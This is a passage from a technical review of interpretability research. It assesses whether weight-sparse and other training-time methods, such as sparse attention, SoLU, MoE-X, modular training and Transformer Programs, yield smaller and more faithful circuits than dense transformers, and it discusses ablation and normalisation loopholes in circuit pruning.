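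Drori closed this loophole by recording the divisors from the full model and reusing them in the pruned one. The circuits became much larger at the same loss, as expected. On same-gender prompts, the new circuits generalised better than the old ones in a sparse model with a stream of 3,072 dimensions, but worse in a model with 1,024 dimensions. Drori found this surprising and suggested that luck with the tuning might explain it, because all 100 runs for each model and task used the same tuned settings.

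With the divisors frozen, the scale that Gao and colleagues fit to the output logits after pruning can still amplify a weak signal.

### How far the criticism reaches

The circuits that Drori criticises were found with a harsher procedure than the original. Drori switched to zero ablation early on because it usually gave much smaller circuits, and later suggested that mean ablation might have been more faithful. With mean ablation, the pronoun circuits had about 100 nodes. A commenter on the post was surprised by the difference, having generally found that zero ablation gives larger circuits.

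Still, better replacement values wouldn't fix everything. Freezing a head's queries and keys at their averages gives every token the same attention score, so the attention pattern becomes uniform, as it does with zeros. The two pronoun rules also give the same answers on all the pruning prompts, so no kind of ablation could tell them apart without more varied prompts.

There is also evidence that some circuits in sparse models reflect the model rather than the pruning. Gao and colleagues used the bracket circuit to predict mistakes on unusual lists, and the unpruned model made those mistakes. Their predictions would probably have failed if the circuit existed only because of the pruning.

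Sheng and Fu (2026), in *Circuit Claims Depend on What Is Extracted and How It Is Compared*, found further support in transformers trained to predict steps of simple logical proofs, some needing one rule and others combining several. In a model with 75% of its weights at zero, they removed the nodes that were in the circuits for combined proofs but not in those for the single rules involved. Accuracy on the five kinds of combined proof fell from 97.5–100% to 29.5–94%, while accuracy on the single rules stayed at 99.5% or higher. The size of the effect varied widely, but because the rest of the model was intact, the nodes must have done something specific in normal operation.

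In the same study, Sheng and Fu also found that the way ties are broken can make circuits look more similar than they are. They compared the ten most important attention heads in a dense model and a 75%-sparse model, where many heads had tied scores. When the program broke ties by head number, the two sets had a Jaccard index of 0.67 on successful predictions. When ties were broken at random, the index fell to 0.03.

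Drori faults the pruning algorithm without concluding that sparse training fails, and says little about whether weight-sparse models are promising. Drori mainly recommends that researchers stop treating small circuit size and low task loss as the only goals, then repeat the comparison between sparse and dense models with a search that also rewards faithfulness.

Faithfulness is hard to measure well. Drori ranked nodes by how much task performance fell when each one was removed, then counted how many of the top 20 were in the circuit. Every circuit Drori examined scored poorly. But the top nodes that the circuits left out were often active almost everywhere and hard to interpret, and Drori suspects that they mainly keep activations in their usual range. If so, a circuit could omit them and still describe the computation correctly.

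### Random and adversarial ablations

One remedy proposed in the comments on Drori's post is to avoid removing everything outside the circuit at once. In a large model, a search can find nodes to exclude whose effects happen to cancel. Suppose the full model has a logit difference of 4 and two excluded nodes contribute +3 and −3. Removing both leaves the difference at 4, so they look irrelevant. Removing only the first lowers it to 1, and removing only the second raises it to 7.

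A stricter test therefore removes different subsets of the excluded nodes, either at random or by choosing the subset that does the most damage. For a circuit $C$ in a model $M$, the adversarial version looks for

$$\max_m D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(M \,\|\, M^m\big), \qquad m_i = 1 \text{ for } i \in C, \quad 0 \le m_i \le 1 \text{ otherwise.}$$

Here $m_i$ is 1 when node $i$ is fully on and 0 when it is fully ablated. The maximum is small for a faithful circuit, meaning the output barely changes whatever happens to the other nodes. According to the commenter, this also removes the need to freeze the normalisation. A circuit that depends on a shrunken stream would fail once the adversary switched some of the other nodes back on.

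The test can be too strict if the adversary chooses a different subset for every prompt, because it can then exploit noise to break even a correct circuit. The commenter's group makes the adversary use the same subset for a whole batch of prompts.

*Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (Braun, Clive-Griffin and Sharkey, 2026) builds both kinds of ablation into a method for splitting a model's weight matrices into simple parts. A second network predicts how important each part is on each token. Parts with an importance of 0 can take any strength from 0 to 1, and training penalises any resulting change in the model's output. Some of the strengths are drawn at random, and others are set by gradient ascent to maximise that change. The paper applies the method to a four-layer language model with 67 million parameters.

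That experiment doesn't settle the dispute about weight-sparse circuits, because it decomposes the weights of an ordinary model. If researchers applied the same test to both models in the 16-fold comparison, both sets of circuits would probably grow, because researchers would have to restore nodes that cancel each other out. The ratio could rise or fall, depending on which model relies more on cancellation.

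### Testing single weights

Researchers can also avoid the problem by testing sparse models without pruning them. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim did this in their study of single weights, which included Drori's sparse and dense story models. Reliable descriptions of when a weight matters were much more common in the sparse model than in the dense one, where very few weights had them. They used no mask, so none of the loopholes above can explain the difference.

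The percentages depend on how strict the test is. The ICML abstract, *The parameters in weight-sparse transformers are interpretable*, gives 17% to 35% for the sparse models and 5% to 9% for the dense ones, based on a single check on new text. For the stricter figures, Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim scored every description on ten separate samples. Stable differences between weights accounted for 85% to 90% of the variation in scores in the sparse models but only 47% in the dense Pythia model, where about half of the variation came from which text was sampled. The stricter test therefore lowered all the percentages but widened the relative gap between sparse and dense models.

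The share of weights found interpretable also depends on which language model writes the descriptions. Across four such models, it differed by up to about 30 percentage points, with stronger models finding more. The ranking of the sparse and dense transformers stayed the same each time, so it is much more trustworthy than any single percentage.

Reading individual weights can reveal more than reading neurons. One neuron in the sparse story model fires on speech verbs such as "said" and "whispered". It has 86 nonzero input weights, and the team examined the 20 with the strongest effects. Six raise its activation on speech verbs, while three lower it on "thought", "believed" and similar words. Others respond to punctuation or single words. Describing the neuron as a speech-verb detector is correct but leaves out how its weights separate speech from thought.

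The method probably misses some interpretable weights, because its descriptions are short programs that use only nearby tokens. One weight in OpenAI's string-closing circuit makes the model less likely to close a string too early. The best description that used only the current token scored −0.98, below the pass mark of 0.75. Letting the program also use the eight preceding tokens raised the score to 0.83. A weight that depends on something further back, or on meaning, would still fail.

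These results support the idea that sparse training makes a model's parts clearer. They don't show that its circuits are small, because a behaviour could depend on thousands of individually clear weights.

### Sparse weights without simpler circuits

Deleting weights after training is different from training a model with few weights. In *Sparse but Not Simpler*, Zhang (2026) removed 70% or 90% of the weights from a trained vision transformer, which classifies images, and then trained the rest further to recover accuracy. For each of 100 kinds of object, a mask search found a small set of nodes that reproduced the model's decision about whether an image showed that object.

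The study avoids several of the problems in Drori's replication. The search targets the model's own decisions, so a circuit gains nothing by correcting the model's mistakes. Removed nodes take their average value. Zhang also stops the normalisation from amplifying what remains by using the divisor

$$\max(s_{\text{full}},\, s_{\text{circuit}}),$$

where the two values are the divisors that the full model and the circuit would use on the same image. Finally, Zhang trims the circuits from all models to the same fidelity, a measure of agreement with the model that corrects for chance, before comparing their sizes.

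These are the results for the main pruning method, which removes weights that are small or receive weak inputs, followed by further training on labelled images:

| Weights removed | Circuit size (share of nodes) | Weights in circuit | Fidelity with limited divisor | Fidelity without the limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 15.0% | baseline | 0.78 | 0.63 |
| 70% | 15.8% | about 3 times fewer | 0.78 | 0.66 |
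| 90% | 15.8% | about 9 times fewer | 0.74 | 0.70 |

The fidelity scores are from before the trimming. The pruned models' circuits look far simpler when measured by number of weights, but they have slightly more nodes. They contain fewer weights only because the whole model does, and their share of the model's weights is no smaller than it was before pruning.

The last two columns show how the normalisation loophole can bias a comparison. Without the limit, the dense model's circuits lose much more fidelity than the 90%-sparse model's. The sparse model's circuits could then look smaller at equal fidelity even if its computation were no simpler. Drori's main comparison of sparse and dense models left the divisors free, so it may have a similar bias.

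Zhang also tested whether the circuits contain what the model depends on. Zhang removed 70% of the weights with no further training, then restored only the removed weights that lay inside the dense model's circuit for one object. Across the 100 objects, this undid 93% of the damage to the model's predictions, while restoring the same number of weights elsewhere undid at most 42%. For the American alligator, removing the weights lowered accuracy from 92% to 48%, and restoring the circuit's weights returned it to 92%. This is strong evidence for the dense circuits, because nearly all of the model keeps running during the test, so the circuit is never tested in isolation.

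The size result is less certain for the sparsest models, which are fragile. When Zhang replaced a random 10% of nodes with their averages, the dense model kept 76% of its accuracy, while the 90%-sparse models kept only 1% or 2%. Using averages may therefore make the sparse models' circuits look larger than they are. When the replacement values came from other images instead, the circuits of one 90%-sparse model were no longer clearly larger than the dense model's, though they weren't clearly smaller either.

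None of this contradicts Gao and colleagues, whose models become sparse gradually during their original training. Zhang suggests that such training can organise a computation around sparsity, while later pruning only removes parts of an existing computation. Nobody has yet tested this by training the same vision model with sparse weights from scratch.

The study does raise doubts about using edge counts to measure simplicity. A LessWrong post by one of the OpenAI researchers, *the difference between activation sparsity, circuit sparsity, and weight sparsity*, points out that sparse weights naturally imply sparse circuits when the units are neurons and residual channels. Edge counts therefore tend to favour weight-sparse models by construction. Drori's node counts suggest that the advantage isn't only an effect of counting edges, but those counts come from the zero-ablation circuits whose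 faithfulness is in doubt.

### Would better methods for dense models close the gap?

The dense model's circuits might also be larger than necessary. Arora and colleagues found much smaller circuits in ordinary models, but most of their improvement came from using neurons instead of the MLP layer's output coordinates. Gao and colleagues already use neurons, measured after the nonlinear function, so that change can't shrink their circuits.

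The rest of the improvement came from better importance scores. Gao and colleagues train a mask instead of ranking nodes by these scores, though better scores might still give the mask a better starting point. The neuron circuits also leave attention untouched, while the 16-fold figure includes attention channels and all reads from and writes to the residual stream.

Removing individual edges could make a bigger difference. To close a 16-fold gap, a search would have to discard about 94% of the dense circuit's edges while finding none to discard in the sparse one. Arora and colleagues could drop about 80% of the possible edges among 1,000 neurons and keep 80% faithfulness. The same reduction would shrink a 16-fold gap to about 3-fold, but this is only a rough guide because their task, model and standard of performance were all different.

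No published study seems to have tested the 16-fold gap directly with a stronger search on the dense model. The closest is *Sparse Weight Decomposition for Efficient Circuit Extraction* (Yan, Huang and colleagues, 2026), which replaces each weight matrix of a trained model with a product of two sparse ones:

$$W \approx AB.$$

Each number between the two multiplications becomes a new unit that reads from a few dimensions and writes to a few others. A search can then score and remove these units like neurons. When the team decomposed all 48 attention and MLP matrices in GPT-2 small, the errors added up and the model's loss rose to 3.90. Further training of the nonzero values lowered it to 3.44. A weight-sparse model that the team trained from scratch with the same number of nonzero weights, about 27 million, reached 3.45. The decomposition used less than 1% as much text as training from scratch.

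The two models' circuits needed roughly similar numbers of edges on greater-than and on a pronoun task. On IOI and on completing Python documentation, removing the weight-sparse model's circuits barely harmed its performance, or even improved it. Either the search missed the parts that matter, or the model hardly does these tasks. The decomposed model's circuits passed this removal test on all four tasks.

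This shows that a dense model can yield circuits as small as those of one particular weight-sparse model, although further training left the decomposed model slightly different from the original. The weight-sparse model was also only mildly sparse. It kept about 320 of every 1,000 weights and had no activation sparsity, whereas OpenAI's sparsest models keep about 1 in 1,000.

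## Sparse attention and other training-time methods

A weight-sparse transformer has to be trained from scratch, which takes far more compute than training a dense model of similar ability. Draye and colleagues instead start from a trained model and make only its attention sparse. This takes much less compute and lets researchers directly compare circuits before and after the change.

### Gates on attention links

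An ordinary attention head can't ignore a token completely, because the softmax gives every token a weight above zero. Penalising these weights would make them small, but small weights still pass information. Draye and colleagues therefore give each link between two tokens a gate that is either open or closed:

$$A_{ij} \sim \mathrm{Bernoulli}\big(\sigma(q_i \cdot k_j)\big), \qquad \mathrm{out}_i = \sum_j A_{ij}\, w_{ij}\, v_j .$$

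Here $q_i$ is the query of the token that receives information, $k_j$ and $v_j$ are the key and value of the token that supplies it, and $w_{ij}$ is the usual softmax weight. The gate $A_{ij}$ is 1 (open) with probability $\sigma(q_i \cdot k_j)$ and 0 otherwise. If a token's query has dot products of 3, −3 and −7 with three keys, the gates open with probabilities of about 0.95, 0.05 and 0.001, so about one gate is open on average. The gates add no parameters, so the original model's weights can be loaded unchanged.

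Training minimises the expected number of open links, subject to a limit $\tau$ on the next-token loss:

$$\max_{\lambda > 0}\, \min_\theta \; \Big[ \sum_\ell \mathbb{E}\,|A_\ell| + \lambda\,(\mathrm{CE} - \tau) \Big].$$

The multiplier $\lambda$ rises when the loss $\mathrm{CE}$ is above the target, which puts more weight on prediction, and falls when the loss is below the target, which puts more weight on closing links. Another term rewards the model for matching the original model's output probabilities. The further training took 7 days for GPT-2 and 14 days for OLMo-7B, each on a single GPU.

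Afterwards, GPT-2 kept an average of 0.22% of its links open and OLMo-7B kept 0.44%, with losses close to their targets. In a 64-token text, 0.22% is fewer than ten links per head, so most tokens receive nothing from a given head. In an ordinary model, the attention weights must sum to 1, and a head that isn't needed often puts most of its attention on the first token. The gates remove the need for this, and in the sparse GPT-2, attention to the first token dropped to almost nothing after the first few layers.

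OLMo-7B largely kept its scores on standard benchmarks. In a preliminary test on long texts, a sparse Llama model with 1 billion parameters found a hidden piece of information 91.9% of the time, compared with 91.8% for a dense model with the same further training. The gates don't make the model faster, and the team's attention code ran slightly slower than the standard fast version.

### Circuits before and after

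The team ranked heads by activation patching and kept the top ones until they accounted for 90% of the logit difference, then did the same for individual links.

In one test, GPT-2 had to continue the second copy of a string of letters. The original model needed 61 of its 144 heads, and the sparse model needed 9. The 9 heads also had cleaner attention patterns: each token attended to a single earlier token a fixed distance back, as expected of induction heads.

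The main comparison used 20 prompts per task. GPT-2 was tested on IOI and greater-than, and OLMo-7B on a longer version of IOI and on completing Python documentation. The sparse models needed 1.4 to 4.5 times fewer heads and 5.4 to 97 times fewer links. These figures come from a separate ranking for each prompt, so they describe single-prompt circuits. The sparse models' circuits were still smaller when the team used one ranking for the whole task.

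### How much follows from the gates themselves

The circuits have fewer links partly because the sparse model has fewer open links to begin with. Suppose the original GPT-2 needs 10% of its links for a task. A sparse model that used all its open links would have a circuit about 45 times smaller, even if its computation for that task were no more selective than the original's. The share of open links that the task needs would be a more informative measure.

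Head counts are less affected because both models have the same number of heads. But several heads in the sparse GPT-2 are almost entirely inactive, so head counts can also fall without the computation for the task becoming simpler. Having fewer active parts still makes the model easier to read, and the sparse model shows that GPT-2 can predict text almost as well with very few links.

Reporting the smaller of the zero-ablation and mean-ablation circuits gives each model its best case, but the two models' circuits may then have been tested with different ablations. In earlier comparisons, changing the replacement value alone could change a circuit's size sixfold. The sparse model may also tolerate ablation better because a link that is nearly always closed contributes close to zero on average, so removing it leaves the model in a normal state. Removing thousands of small contributions from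 a dense model disturbs it much more.

The search tested parts one at a time, so it couldn't account for backups or interactions, and the team didn't try mask learning or Edge Pruning on the dense model. Draye and colleagues present the copying result as evidence that sparse models are easier to analyse "under simple ranking-based methods", which is a narrower claim than that the dense model has no small circuit. These comparisons also used the original model as the baseline. A copy given the same further training without the penalty would have shown how much of the change came from sparsity.

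### Explaining the original model

The sparse model's circuits only partly match the original's. On IOI and greater-than, the most important heads in the two versions of GPT-2 overlapped by about 40% to 50%. For individual links, the overlap was 5% to 10%, compared with 2% to 5% for randomly matched heads. The penalty on differences in output doesn't prevent this, because it constrains only the model's predictions, not how the model computes them.

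Draye and colleagues accept this result. They write that their goal is "not to preserve the computational circuit" of the dense model, and they regard reorganisation as the method's purpose. A circuit found in the sparse model is therefore a hypothesis about the dense model. Testing it would require patching the corresponding heads in the dense model, where about half of the important heads may be different.

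Alternatively, the sparse model could replace the original, so that its circuits explain the model people use. This is more realistic for this method than for weight-sparse transformers, because it works on a 7-billion-parameter model with a modest increase in loss. However, even an increase of 0.04 can cancel the gains from a lot of training, and the circuits would still need the same faithfulness checks as any others.

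### Tracing attention in attribution graphs

Sparse attention also helps with a weakness of attribution graphs, which show that one feature influences another but not why the heads between them attend where they do. Draye and colleagues trained a cross-layer transcoder on each version of GPT-2 and asked which attention components carry each edge. They measured a component's share by freezing it and calculating how much of the edge's strength disappeared:

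$$a(h) = f J g - f J_h\, g .$$

Here $f$ is the vector that the source feature writes, $g$ is the vector that the target feature reads, $J$ combines all the linear routes between them, and $J_h$ leaves out the routes through component $h$. If an edge's strength is 2.0 and freezing one head reduces it to 0.5, that head carries 1.5, or 75% of the total.

Across ten graphs, the sparse model needed 16.1 times fewer key–query pairs and 3.4 times fewer heads to account for 90% of an edge. A key–query pair is one link between two tokens in one head, so the first figure favors the sparse model by construction, as the link counts above do. The time per graph still fell from several hours to several minutes, because closed links contribute exactly nothing and the program can skip them.

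For the prompt "The opposite of 'large' is", the sparse model's graph had 82 features after pruning. Five heads carried 80% of the influence from the features for "large" to the answer "small", compared with more than forty in the dense model. Researchers could then trace why those five heads attend to "large". Their keys respond to features for size and for opposites, while their queries respond mainly to features that fire inside quotation marks.

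This is the best argument for the method because it fills in a step the dense graph leaves out. The evidence is limited to GPT-2, since training a transcoder for OLMo-7B would have taken too much compute. The two models also have separately trained transcoders, so some of the difference between their graphs could come from the transcoders' features.

### Softmax linear units

Other training-time methods change the MLP layers. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Softmax Linear Units*, replaced the usual activation function with one that makes neurons compete:

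$$\mathrm{SoLU}(x) = x \cdot \mathrm{softmax}(x).$$

The layer turns the inputs (4, 0, 0, 0) into roughly (4, 0, 0, 0), and (1, 1, 1, 1) into (¼, ¼, ¼, ¼). The function preserves a signal on one neuron but shrinks a signal spread over many, which should make the model more likely to represent each concept with its own neuron.

On its own, the function made models perform like ordinary ones 30% to 50% smaller. Adding a normalisation step after it restored the lost performance. The team compared the resulting models with ordinary transformers that had the same design and training settings, from 1 layer to 64 layers and about 50 billion parameters. At every size, the new models performed like ordinary ones between 0.95 and 1.05 times as large.

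To compare interpretability, three of the researchers looked at text that strongly activated each neuron, without knowing which model the neuron came from. They judged whether one rule explained at least 80% of the strongest activations. In models with up to 40 layers, the share of neurons that passed rose from about 35% to 60%. In the 64-layer model, it rose only from 33% to 42%. That is a difference of about five neurons out of the 60 from each model, which could easily be chance.

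The normalisation step also weakens the result. It rescales the layer's output, so a spread-out signal that SoLU has shrunk can return to its former size. Elhage and colleagues concluded that some concepts may still be in superposition, hidden in small activations that the raters never saw. They later became more pessimistic about the rating method, because a neuron can have one clear meaning when it fires strongly and several when it fires weakly. The study inspected some individual neurons and their effects but didn't compare circuits.

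### Wide layers with few active neurons

A later comparison was less favourable to SoLU. In *Mixture of Experts Made Intrinsically Interpretable*, Yang, Venhoff and colleagues (2025) trained small transformers on the written moves of chess games. The position of every piece is known, which provides a reference for what neurons should represent. To compute their coverage score, they found the neuron that best predicted each fact about the board, then averaged the results across facts. A second score measures how well the neurons together recover the board.

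MoE-X is a mixture of experts whose many small MLPs are mathematically equivalent to one very wide MLP layer with most neurons off. It increases this sparsity by using an activation function that outputs exactly zero for negative inputs and by sending each token to the experts likely to have the fewest active neurons. With this activation function, the average number of active neurons fell from about 4,091 to 166.

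| Model | Validation loss | Coverage | Board reconstruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dense GPT-2 design | 0.213 | 0.356 | 0.608 |
| SoLU | 0.216 | 0.306 | 0.343 |
| Standard mixture of experts | 0.212 | 0.424 | 0.734 |
| MoE-X | 0.211 | 0.428 | 0.840 |

SoLU scored below the ordinary model on both measures. This test differs in kind from the human ratings and used much smaller models, but it shows that a method can improve one measure of interpretability and worsen another.

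Yang and colleagues matched the chess models on parameters used per token. The dense model and MoE-X both use 4,096 neurons per token, but MoE-X selects them from a pool of 16,384. Coverage counts only the best neuron for each fact, so a larger pool raises the score even if the neurons are no cleaner. The team found that wider dense models also scored better. Almost all of the gain in coverage came from switching to a mixture of experts, while MoE-X's additions to that design mainly improved reconstruction.

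In the tests on ordinary text, the small MoE-X model used 180 million parameters per token and GPT-2 small used 124 million, so MoE-X's better predictions are partly due to its size. Its neurons were about as easy to describe as the features of a sparse autoencoder trained on GPT-2. Yang and colleagues didn't search for circuits in either model.

Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina (2026), in *Sparse Transformer*, separate the effects of width and sparsity more carefully. Their five-layer model, trained on children's stories, has 8,192 neurons in each MLP layer but keeps only the eight largest activations for each token. They compared it with one dense model of equal loss and another of equal width. A language model wrote a description of each of 100 neurons, then used it to judge which passages would activate the neuron. Guessing would be right half the time:

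| Model | Accuracy of neuron descriptions |
|---|---|
| Dense, equal loss | 60.5% |
| Dense, equal width | 66.7% |
| Sparse | 86.6% |

Width alone therefore explains only a small part of the gain. Sparsity also has fairly little effect on the loss. A formula fitted to 35 models predicts that a layer needs to be only about 2.3 times as wide to keep the same loss when its active neurons are cut from 64 to 8.

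Korznikov and colleagues also looked for circuits in the sparse model by adding neurons until the circuit gave the model's chosen word at least 95% of its original probability. For "Jack was hungry so he went looking for something to", 11 neurons were enough to predict "eat". Removing them left 20% of the original probability, so they weren't the only neurons involved. For 14 of 15 other prompts, a circuit of at most 50 neurons reached the 95% target, and the median was 12.

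There is no dense circuit to compare these with, which matters because Arora and colleagues found that about 200 neurons could be enough for subject–verb agreement in an ordinary model with 8 billion parameters. The sparse model activates at most 40 neurons at any one token, so small circuits are again partly built in.

A model with known units is also useful for testing post-hoc methods. Korznikov and colleagues trained a sparse autoencoder and a transcoder on one layer, then checked whether their features matched the output vectors of the layer's neurons. The average cosine similarity, where 1 is a perfect match, was 0.71 for the transcoder and 0.47 for the autoencoder. When they trained a narrower, dense MLP to imitate the sparse one, each dense neuron mixed about 150 of the sparse neurons. This is what superposition would look like, but the experiment forced the mixing by giving the dense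 MLP fewer neurons.

### Training for modules

Some researchers have tried to make networks easier to divide into parts. *Clusterability in Neural Networks* (2021) describes an early version of this idea, a training penalty that made simple networks separate into clusters with little loss of accuracy. *Seeing is Believing* (Liu, Gan and Tegmark, 2023) introduces brain-inspired modular training, which gives every neuron a position in space, penalises long connections, and swaps neurons when this shortens their connections. *Inducing, Detecting and Characterising Neural Modules* (2025) extends the approach to reinforcement learning.

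One study tested modular training with a circuit search. Nainani (2024), in *Evaluating Brain-Inspired Modular Training in Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability*, used activation patching on networks that recognise handwritten digits. These were simple MLPs, not transformers. To find a circuit for detecting circles, Nainani patched activations from images of an 8 into runs on images of a 3. A control network had only an L1 penalty, which pushes weights towards zero wherever the neurons are:

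| Training | Connections absent from the circle circuit | Gap between circuit and network (logits) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 86.4% | 8.9 |
| L1 penalty only | 95.5% | 2.3 |
| Modular | 98.6% | 1.3 |

Most of the improvement over the ordinary network came from the L1 penalty. On a second task, detecting straight lines, the gaps for the L1 and modular networks were 1.38 and 1.33, a difference well within the margin of error. The search kept the top neurons in each layer, so a network with fewer weights would have fewer connections among those neurons anyway. Nainani notes that already sparse networks produce sparser circuits. Modular training also made little difference to search time, which fell from 95.4 to 93.8 seconds for circles.

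### Models that convert into programs

*Learning Transformer Programs* (Friedman, Wettig and Chen, 2023) avoids the circuit search entirely by restricting a transformer so that a script can turn it into Python code after training. The residual stream holds separate named variables, such as the token and its position. Each attention head reads chosen variables, follows a learned matching rule, and writes its result to a new variable. The MLP layers act as lookup tables.

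During training, each choice between variables or rules is a soft mixture that gradually sharpens. At the end, the script keeps the most likely option for each choice. The resulting code computes exactly what the final model computes, so it is faithful to the model, and a programmer can trace an answer with an ordinary debugger.

The programs exceeded 99% accuracy on five of seven small tasks, such as sorting or reversing a short sequence. Standard transformers did better on most tasks, by more than 50 percentage points in the hardest setting. On recognising names in news articles, the program scored 76.1 on a combined measure of precision and recall, against 70.5 for a standard transformer. Friedman and colleagues compared performance but didn't search the standard models for circuits.

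The learned programs can be complicated. A person can write a sorting program with two layers and one head, while the best learned one had three layers with eight heads each. A smaller learned version was still about 300 lines long, not counting its final table of weights, and relied on many partial rules. For example, one head attends to a 1 when the program is filling the early positions and to a 4 when it is filling later ones.

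Lee, Oozeer and Quirke (2026), in *What Accuracy Hides In Learned Transformer Programs*, found that high accuracy on individual tokens can hide wrong answers. Their best baseline program for ranking numbers by frequency got 82.9% of tokens right but only 16.5% of complete answers. Making a model's soft choices discrete can also destroy a good solution. A partly trained addition model got 90.5% of answers right in its soft form, but the program extracted from it got only 14.2% right.

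Readable code did help with one error. A program that counts how often each number appears was perfect on its test set but output six when given seven copies of 4. The code showed that it had counted seven correctly but had no output label for "seven". After Lee and colleagues added examples with larger counts, five retrained models were right on all 335,922 possible inputs of up to seven numbers drawn from six symbols. Few claims about a circuit in an ordinary model have been tested this completely.

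The frequency-ranking program was harder to understand. Given 1, 3, 4, 3, 4, 4, 4, it should have answered 4, 3, 1 but answered 4, 4, 1. The code correctly counted four 4s, then multiplied this count by learned weights that lowered the score for 3 by 8.6 and the score for 4 by only 1.4. The team could explain this one mistake but not the program's overall method, because the final answer is a sum of many learned weights.

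### What the studies matched

The studies differ in what they compare and whether they look for circuits at all:

| Method | Dense baseline | Matched on | Circuit search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse attention (Draye and colleagues) | The original model | Loss, approximately | Both models |
| SoLU (Elhage and colleagues) | Ordinary transformers | Design and training settings | None |
| MoE-X (Yang and colleagues) | GPT-2 design | Parameters used per token, for chess | None |
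| Few active neurons (Korznikov and colleagues) | Two dense models | Loss or width | Sparse model only |
| Modular training (Nainani) | Ordinary MLP | Architecture | Both networks |
| Transformer Programs (Friedman and colleagues) | Standard transformers | Approximate size | None, since the code shows the computation |

Matching models on loss is difficult because it can introduce other differences between them. *Scaling Interpretable Transformers with Parity Bottleneck Layers* (2026) applies another interpretable design to a model with 1.3 billion parameters. For its performance tests, the dense baseline stopped training early, once its loss was within 1% of the interpretable model's. Training normally ends with a period of shrinking updates, and a model stopped before this period may not have settled. The interpretability experiments therefore use a second dense model, trained on 3 billion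 tokens, a budget chosen so that it would finish this period at the target loss. Two models matched in this way can still have seen different amounts of text, which may affect the comparison, since Gao and colleagues found that more training data generally made circuits larger.
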